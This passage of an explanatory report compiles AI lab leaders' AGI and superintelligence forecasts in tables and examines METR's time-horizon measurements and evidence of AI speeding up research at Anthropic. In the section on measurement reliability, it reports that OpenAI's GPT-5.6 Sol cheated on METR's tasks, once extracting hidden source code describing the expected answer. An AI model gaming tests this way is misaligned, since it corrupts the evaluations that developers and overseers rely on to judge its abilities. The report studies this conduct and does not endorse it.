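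His newest forecast came on November 10, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be gone in "less than a decade". He did not give a date for powerful AI, but the forecast allows a rough estimate of the latest date he had in mind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. If ending these diseases took five years, powerful AI would have to exist by about November 2031, and if it took ten, it would have to exist already. A company selling shares also has a reason to choose the optimistic end of the range.

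| Said | Speaker and occasion | Claim | Date implied | Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Amodei, essay | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | From 2026 | "Could" | Powerful AI |
| Jan. 2025 | Amodei, Davos | Two to three years | Jan. 2027 to Jan. 2028 | None | Better than almost all people at almost all tasks |
| Feb. 2025 | Amodei, Paris | 2026 or 2027 | By end of 2027 | None | Nobel level in many fields |
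| March 2025 | Anthropic, White House submission | As soon as late 2026 or 2027 | From late 2026 | "Could" | "Matching or exceeding" Nobel winners |
| Jan. 2026 | Amodei, Davos | A few years at most | About 2029 | None | Nobel level in many fields |
| Jan. 2026 | Amodei, Davos | Six to twelve months | July 2026 to Jan. 2027 | "Might" | Most or all of software engineering |
| Jan. 2026 | Amodei, essay | As little as one to two years | From Jan. 2027 | "Could" | Powerful AI |
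| Feb. 2026 | Amodei, podcast | One to three years | By Feb. 2029 | About 50% | Country of geniuses |
| Feb. 2026 | Amodei, podcast | Ten years | By Feb. 2036 | About 90% | Country of geniuses |
| May 2026 | Clark | By 2027; by end of 2028 | As stated | About 30%; about 60% | AI builds its successor alone |
| Nov. 2026 | Amodei, investor video | Less than a decade | By Nov. 2036 | None | End of several major diseases |

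### Google DeepMind

Hassabis has given more dates than anyone else at Google DeepMind, and his appear to have moved the most. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably three to five years away", or 2028 to 2030. That May, an interviewer at Google's developer conference asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030. Hassabis said just after, and Google cofounder Sergey Brin, on stage with him, said before.

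By June, Demis Hassabis had changed his estimate to perhaps a 50% chance of AGI in the next five to ten years. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports that he gave this estimate in The Big Interview, an interview series by the magazine WIRED. The other 50% covers every later date and the possibility that AGI never arrives, so "AGI in five to ten years" is an incomplete summary of his view.

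At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis appeared to give two different forecasts in one week. On the main stage, the moderator reminded him of his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". In a separate session with Kantrowitz, he said one or two more big breakthroughs would probably be necessary (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz 2026). *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus 2026) includes a transcript of that session in which he puts AGI five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036.

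The difference may come from the definition. The moderator on the main stage asked about "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit. Hassabis set a higher standard when he spoke with Kantrowitz. The system would have to found a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and discover something like general relativity. It would also need "physical intelligence", including the bodily control of elite athletes, which he thought robots were a long way from achieving. Requiring physical as well as cognitive abilities should make the expected date later.

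Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, compared this forecast with one Hassabis made at Stanford a few months later, "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Marcus agrees with the slower forecast. In late May, Hassabis had told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but had begun to see 2029 as possible. He also admitted that some of his recent language had been "a little bit provocative", because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He was explaining phrases such as "foothills of the singularity", and did not say he had adjusted his dates for the same reason.

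Hassabis said on the 20VC podcast that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. He considered this consistent with Legg's 2010 prediction that AGI would take twenty years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

Hassabis made the latest change in October 2026, when he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years away. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His new range runs from October 2028 to October 2029, and the headline of Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives only the earliest year. He did not give a probability. Since August he has been chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chair of DeepMind, and he no longer runs the lab from day to day, according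 to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026).

His new, narrower window lies entirely inside the 2028–2030 range he gave in January 2025, which he had moved away from for about a year and a half. It is a large change from his views at Davos in January 2026, but little different from his January 2025 forecast.

Hassabis's definition in October was again the full range of human cognitive abilities. He illustrated it with a test based on Einstein's work, which press accounts describe differently. In one, a system gets only what people knew by 1911 and has to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In Exame's version, it gets the knowledge of 1901 and has to make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Neither account mentions physical skill. If Hassabis had dropped that requirement since Davos, his date could have moved some years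 earlier without any change in his view of the technology.

Legg gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, a forecast that has barely changed in more than a decade. Minimal AGI only has to do what most people can typically do, so it should arrive before the system Hassabis describes. For most of 2025 and 2026, Legg's date was at least two years earlier than Hassabis's, but since October the two have nearly coincided. Either Hassabis now expects machines to go from ordinary human ability to Einstein's very quickly, or he has become more optimistic than Legg about progress overall.

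Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, is a little more cautious. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that he expected AGI slightly after 2030, and that the definition did not matter much because progress by then would be dramatic either way. Without a fixed definition, his date is almost impossible to check.

| Said | Speaker and occasion | Claim | Date implied | Probability | What it refers to |
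|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 2025 | Hassabis, Kantrowitz | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | "Probably" | All human cognitive capabilities |
| May 2025 | Hassabis, Google conference | Just after 2030 | About 2031 | None | AGI |
| By June 2025 | Hassabis, The Big Interview | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | "Maybe" 50% | All human cognitive capabilities |
| June 2025 | Pichai, podcast | Slightly after 2030 | Early 2030s | None | AGI, not defined |
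| Dec. 2025 | Hassabis, Axios | Five to ten years | Dec. 2030 to Dec. 2035 | "Could" | AGI |
| Dec. 2025 | Legg | By 2028 | 2028 | 50% | Minimal AGI |
| Jan. 2026 | Hassabis, Davos main stage | By the end of the decade | About 2030 | 50%, in the moderator's words | All human cognitive capabilities |
| Jan. 2026 | Hassabis, Kantrowitz | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | None | The same, plus physical skill |
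| May 2026 | Hassabis, Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | None | AGI |
| Mid-2026 | Hassabis, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | "Maybe" | AGI |
| Oct. 2026 | Hassabis, WSJ magazine | Two to three years | Oct. 2028 to Oct. 2029 | None | Full range of human cognition |

### Why so many dates fall in 2028

Leaders of all three companies have named 2028, but for different milestones. OpenAI wants its automated researcher by March of that year. Anthropic's Clark gives 60% odds that an AI will have built its successor on its own by December 2028. At Google DeepMind, Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, and Hassabis's range for full human cognition starts in October 2028.

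One of these events could easily happen without another. OpenAI could meet its target by building a very good automated researcher that learns nothing from one month to the next, and Legg's minimal AGI would still not exist. Legg could also be right about minimal AGI without Clark's event having happened, if a machine could learn ordinary jobs as people do but was no use at designing better AI.

Clark's odds also give a rough idea of how ambitious OpenAI's target is. If his 30 percentage points for 2028 are spread evenly over the year, the chance of a system that needs nobody at all by the end of March is about 38%. OpenAI's automated researcher is an easier goal, so its chances should be better, but Clark's figures are no reason to treat March 2028 as the expected date.

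The forecasts with probabilities would be difficult to judge even at the end of 2028. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of appearing by then, and either outcome would fit that forecast equally well. Hassabis gave a window without a probability, so his forecast should be judged at the end of that window, in October 2029.

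## The dates given by other industry leaders

Leaders outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given dates that range from the end of 2026 to the 2040s, excluding those that have already passed. Much of that range comes from differences in what they are predicting. Some have given dates for AI that can do office work, others for AI that can outthink all of humanity combined, and Elon Musk has given dates for both.

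### Work done at a computer

On August 31, 2026, Musk wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning work that doesn't involve shaping physical matter. Marcus (2026) quotes the post in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and doubts the prediction. According to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline*, Musk was replying to Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web company Vercel and had warned that agents could eventually find and exploit software flaws by themselves. Although they were discussing hacking, "anything digital" also covers writing a novel and managing a company's accounts for a year.

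About three weeks later, Musk dropped the exception for physical work. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had reposted his May 2021 forecast that nearly every science would effectively become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk called this too conservative and said AI would beat people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. The Russian report *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026) lists medicine and archaeology, which both involve a good deal of manual work, among Chollet's examples.

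The two men were also forecasting different things. Chollet predicted a change in method, with simulation and large datasets coming to drive research. That could happen with people still doing most of the science. Mehta (2026) similarly argues in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* that a growing role for AI in research does not amount to mastery of every discipline.

Musk's earliest date is even sooner. At Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be smarter than any one person by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest.

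Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft gave a similar date for a more modest claim. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of people who work at a computer, such as lawyers and accountants, within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. A Fortune headline gave the forecast as 18 months for "all white-collar work", leaving out the word "most" and the earlier date. As the example of 100 workers showed, an AI that does most tasks may not be able to do any whole job.

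In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he expected an AI engineering agent about as good as a mid-level engineer to arrive that year. In July 2026, he told Meta's staff that agents had advanced more slowly than he had expected.

### Beyond all of humanity

Musk gives later dates for AI that exceeds all humans combined, and he keeps placing it about five years away. In April 2024 he said the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years, or by April 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he said AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, according to RYT9's *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). That would be around July 2031, 27 months later than his 2024 forecast.

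Headlines can make Musk look even less consistent than he is. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported his July forecast but left "the sum of" out of its title. A reader who saw only that headline and the post of August 31 might think he had brought his date forward by more than three years in about five weeks, when he was talking about two different milestones. The July forecast is also harder to check because, like Altman's remark about intellectual capacity in data centers, it needs a unit for adding up intelligence, and there isn't one.

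Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has changed both his date and his description. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024) reports that in June 2024 he said he was born to create artificial superintelligence, which he defined as AI 10,000 times smarter than a human. He expected it within ten years. A year later he said SoftBank aimed to lead the superintelligence era within ten years (Tomás, 2025, *SoftBank aims to lead artificial super intelligence era*). The often-cited date of 2035 comes from this statement, but it is a business target for SoftBank, and Son has since moved his forecast to well before then.

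In June 2026 Son told CNBC that superintelligence would arrive within two years. He had learned from Altman and OpenAI's engineers that one AI model was designing a future one, according to Quartz (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson would not comment on unreleased models but said the company already used AI in developing them. Son also said that his original forecast of ten years, made in June 2024, had been deliberately cautious to avoid shocking people, and that he had privately expected four. If he remembers correctly, he has expected superintelligence by June 2028 all along, and only his public forecast has moved, by six years. Nobody can check what he privately believed in 2024, and SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

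Masayoshi Son now expects much less than he described in 2024. 陳, in *「超級智慧」即將到來！孫正義：AI正在設計OpenAI下一代模型*, reports him as saying that within two years AI would surpass people in 70% to 80% of fields of knowledge, and might be ten times as capable as the average person in the fields where it is already ahead. His 2024 figure was 10,000 times. The average person is also a low standard in most specialist fields. Most people know almost no cardiology, for example, so a system could fit Son's description and still be worse than a good cardiologist.

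Later that month Son asked SoftBank's shareholders for another 10 or 15 years to pursue superintelligence, according to The Next Web (2026). That would keep him at work until at least 2036, eight years after he expects superintelligence to exist. Perhaps he wants the time to make money from it. NDTV's *'Superintelligence Can Become Super Dangerous'* reports that he warned in Kyoto in October that superintelligence could be "super dangerous" in the wrong hands, but it gives no new date.

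Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". He was slightly more specific in his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years". If "few" means two to five, the forecast is for August 2028 to August 2031. He was describing something that ordinary people can use, so an internal system of the kind Altman expects by the end of 2026 would not fulfill his forecast. The essay came a month after his remark about slow agents, and its wording is vague enough to allow for a delay of a year or two.

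Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, sounded more urgent, writing on November 22, 2026, that "superintelligence is arriving." TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his post at length. Wang described the next year as the period in which people's choices would matter most, not as a date for superintelligence's arrival. He argued that AI already has the intelligence to surpass people in every field and lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

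His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had announced the day before. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) describes the problem as solved, but Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, notes that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Even if the proof is correct, the gaps Wang lists could take a long time to close. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, but a drug trial takes years no matter how capable the system that designed the drug is.

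### Longer ranges

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the widest range. In November 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a machine that learns as well as a person does, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. It would start out like a very bright teenager who knows no trade and would learn each job by doing it. In an earlier speech at the University of Toronto he had said that AI will one day be able to do everything people can, but TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist* gives no year for this.

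Suleyman's forecast for AGI is also much later than his forecast for office work. In December 2024 he told The Verge that AGI was plausible within two to five generations of hardware. A generation takes 18 to 24 months, so the full range is 3 to 10 years, or December 2027 to December 2034. He leaned toward five to seven years. He said that robotics accounted for much of his caution. His definition of AGI included physical labor, so his two forecasts can both be right. Microsoft has more recently published The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between him and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Its description refers to "a future of vastly greater intelligence" but gives no year.

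His boss, Satya Nadella, proposed 10% economic growth as the test for AGI but didn't say when he expected it. Governments publish growth figures after the fact and then revise them, so if the economy passed Nadella's test, people would learn of it months late.

Leaders of Chinese labs have said less about dates. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years (July 2026, 2029 or 2034), and that it would happen within our lifetimes. He added that even within DeepSeek there was no consensus on how to get there. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen that AI could take over the rest of the work people do in the next 10 to 20 years (2035 to 2045). Chen's milestone is unusually demanding because it also requires companies to hand the work over to AI, which could happen years after AI is able to do it.

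Alibaba's Eddie Wu has called AGI a certainty. The closest he has come to giving a date was in September 2025, when he announced a plan for Alibaba's data centers to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, in preparation for superintelligence. The plan doesn't show when he expects superintelligence, because a company might build that much capacity by 2032 whether it expected superintelligence in 2030 or 2040.

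### The dissenters

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs. In Paris in September 2026, he called LLMs, the technology behind most of these forecasts, "not a viable path" to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reported in French. AMI is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. His design, JEPA, converts what it observes into a simplified internal description and predicts how that description will change, so it can ignore details that don't matter.

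He supports this by comparing the data that LLMs and children take in. A typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens (pieces of words), which would take a person some 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. Yet a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch, according to Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*. LeCun infers that text alone leaves out most of what people know about the world. The comparison shows that children get a different kind of data, but not that a machine needs the same kind. Much of what the eye takes in is repetitive, and blind children also grow up intelligent.

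In the March 2025 interview that Xataka draws on, LeCun also said that LLMs have a gigantic memory but cannot invent new solutions. That claim has held up less well than his argument about the physical world, since OpenAI and Anthropic now report that their models help to solve open problems in mathematics. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes him still calling LLMs a dead end in July. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he thinks Amodei is "deluded".

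LeCun's objection is to LLMs and does not depend on a date. If world models produced human-level AI in 2031, he would have been right about LLMs, and Hassabis would have been only slightly too optimistic about when AGI would arrive.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's Autopilot team, dissented in October 2025. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. He meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, whereas OpenAI's Charter requires only "most" such work. He also said the industry was pretending that its agents were amazing when their output was "slop".

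Karpathy changed his mind about the agents within weeks. *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic* (Alberto, 2026) quotes him as saying in December 2025 that he had never felt "this much behind as a programmer". In May 2026 he joined Anthropic, where he was to use Claude to speed up the early stages of training new models, according to The Decoder's *Prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy picks Anthropic over former home OpenAI*. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as writing in October that a small group of professionals were experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

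In these remarks, Karpathy does not give a new date to replace 2035. AGI as he defines it could remain far off even if coding agents improved enormously, because his definition covers every kind of paid work. But he made his estimate when he thought poorly of agents, so it would be a mistake to cite it as his current view.

### Which disagreements are about the date

The table is in order of the earliest date that each statement allows.

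| Implied date | Speaker and when | What will exist |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026, 2029 or 2034 | Liang, July 2024 | AGI, not defined |
| End of 2026, at latest 2027 | Musk, Jan. 2026 | AI smarter than any one person |
| Feb. to Aug. 2027 | Suleyman, Feb. 2026 | Automation of most tasks done at a computer |
| End of 2027 | Musk, Aug. 2026 | Superhuman AI for anything digital |
| End of 2027, at latest 2028 | Musk, Sept. 2026 | AI that beats people in all fields |
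| Dec. 2027 to Dec. 2034 | Suleyman, Dec. 2024 | AGI, including physical labor |
| By June 2028 | Son, June 2026 | Superintelligence; AI ahead of people in 70% to 80% of fields |
| Aug. 2028 to Aug. 2031 | Zuckerberg, Aug. 2026 | Superintelligence that people can use |
| April 2029 | Musk, April 2024 | More "sentient compute" in AI than in all people |
| 2030 or 2031 | Musk, Jan. 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity together |
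| Nov. 2030 to Nov. 2045 | Sutskever, Nov. 2025 | A machine that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman |
| July 2031 | Musk, July 2026 | AI beyond the sum of human intelligence |
| By June 2035 | Son, June 2025 | SoftBank leading in superintelligence (a target) |
| About Oct. 2035 | Karpathy, Oct. 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task |
| Nov. 2035 to Nov. 2045 | Chen, Nov. 2025 | AI doing all the remaining human work |
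| No year | Wang, Nov. 2026 | Superintelligence, "arriving" |
| No year | Nadella, Feb. 2025 | World economic growth of 10% |
| No year | Wu, Sept. 2025 | AGI, then superintelligence |
| Never, from LLMs alone | LeCun, Sept. 2026 | Humanlike intelligence |

The clearest disagreement about a date is between what Musk said in September 2026 and what Karpathy said in October 2025. Their dates are seven or eight years apart, even though they were talking about nearly the same system, since AI that beats people in all fields could presumably do any paid task. Some of that gap may reflect the eleven months between their statements, during which Karpathy became much more impressed with AI.

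Suleyman and Sutskever disagree far less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. By late 2027 a company could have automated most office tasks by training its models on each task separately. Suleyman would then have been right, but the machine Sutskever predicts, which would learn a new job as a person does, might still be many years away.

LeCun and Amodei mean much the same thing by a "country of geniuses", but LeCun disputes the claim that larger LLMs will produce one. He would still dispute it if the predicted date were five years later.

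## How the leaders get from today's systems to a date

Company leaders seldom show how they arrived at a date, but most of their forecasts combine three arguments. The first is that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks, and the trend may continue. The second is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which should bring later advances sooner. The third is that current systems lack some abilities that people have, and nobody knows when developers will add them. The supply of chips and electricity limits how fast any of this can happen.

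### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages their successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

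P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. The exponent k controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour math problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

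In March 2025, METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that rate continued, horizons would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Growth has since been much faster. In March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is at least four doublings in about a year.

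### From 16 hours to a working year

The number of doublings still needed is log₂(target ÷ current horizon). Going from 16 hours to a 167-hour working month takes 3.4 doublings, and going from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour working year takes 7.0. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, was only 3 hours 6 minutes. The table starts from March 2026 and compares a doubling every four months, which is close to the recent rate, with the older rate of a doubling every seven months.

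| Success rate | Task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Working month | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| 50% | Working year | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |
| 80% | Working month | 5.8 | 23 months (Feb. 2028) | 40 months (July 2029) |
| 80% | Working year | 9.3 | 37 months (April 2029) | 65 months (Aug. 2031) |

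Six of the eight dates fall between 2028 and 2030, as do many of the leaders' forecasts. On the faster trend, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by February 2028, a month before OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. That would make the target look reasonable if real research resembled METR's tasks.

An employer might want more than 80% reliability. A curve through both of Mythos Preview's horizons has a k of about 0.84 and drops to 99% success at tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the four-minute figure only illustrates how much the horizon depends on the chosen success rate. METR does expect horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace.

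### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When a model solves nearly every task, METR learns little about where it would start to fail. The 16-hour figure is a minimum, so the 50% dates in the table could be too late.

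The uncertainty was already large for the previous record holder, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated 12 hours for it, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, so at four months per doubling, the measurement error alone spans 15 months of progress.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR (2026) reported in June that the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in one task. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating, and METR trusts neither figure. The four-month trend reaches a working month around October 2027 if it starts from the lower figure, while the higher figure would mean AI had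 already passed that point in June 2026.

The human times are uncertain as well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, mostly its own peers. METR says its estimates are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. If such a person would need a quarter of the time, a task measured at a month would take them about a week, and the dates in the table would be two doublings later, or eight months on the faster trend.

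### A long task is not a job

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and all come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field with a horizon a hundredth as long is 6.6 doublings behind, or more than two years on the faster trend. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

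In its November update, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates from its own research that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting a curve like METR's to these results gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, nearly as fast as on METR's tests, but was still far below 16 hours. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each month has only two data points, so these estimates are uncertain, especially the 80% horizons, which are well below the length of the shortest tasks in the data.

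Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison and reaches a stronger conclusion. Naam calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If performance on real work improved as quickly as test scores, closing a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam argues that performance on real work improves more slowly and that the gap is growing. His comparison depends partly on how OpenAI and Google estimate the length of their tasks, but those tasks are closer to a job than METR's are.

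On November 20, METR added much longer tasks to its tests, along with open-ended ones that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The full title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

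### The research loop

Amodei bases his forecast less on the length of tasks AI can complete than on how AI speeds up research. At Davos in January 2026, he described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better at both. He also named things that AI cannot simply speed up, including chips, chip manufacturing and model training time, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

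Those slow parts limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose people developing a new model spend six months writing code and analyzing results and six months waiting for experiments and training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, the total falls from 12 months to 6.5, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, research would go only twice as fast. To do better, AI would have to shorten the waiting too, for example by choosing experiments that need less computing power.

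The figures in this example are close to what METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company as a whole seemed to be progressing about twice as fast as before. The actual split between work and waiting is not public, so the similarity does not show that waiting is what holds Anthropic back.

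### What METR found at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares the company's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the growth rate was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

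A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had discussed other explanations for the jump in scores that came with Mythos. Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors, or it might have made an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times what it was before.

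METR noted that the index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also noted that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The newer internal models make that reading hard to maintain. They also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had given when it released Haiku 5.5.

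Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who complained that the published report "is missing too much", and mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

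There is some reason to trust METR anyway. According to thezvi, its team had not expected to find much acceleration. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported. Understating it would have been an odd choice if Anthropic wanted to impress investors before its stock market listing.

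### How much of the research AI does

Employees' opinions are much weaker evidence. The figure of 12 times came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave it little weight, partly because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

More usefully, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 70% of its compute is as productive as a team with all its compute and no agents, the agents are worth about 43% more compute. By the same reasoning, the answer about staff makes them worth about 67% more people. These are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they are far below 12 times.

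Anthropic also has an index of who does its AI research and development. In September, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would therefore have to come from AI helping people with work that people still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

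The index is also a poor basis for a date. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August 2026 reaches 76% in August 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 92% in February 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), largely drafted by language models and checked by people, suggests that anyone who expects AGI to take a long time should reconsider if AI automates more than half of AI research. Both projections pass 50% before August 2027. But a system may take over routine work quickly and then stop improving when it reaches the parts that need judgment.

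In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's estimate does not contradict this, because it came several weeks later, included newer models, and has a range whose low end is well below a factor of two. It is reasonable to conclude that Anthropic has sped up and that AI is probably the main reason, but the evidence for a full doubling is recent and mostly secret.

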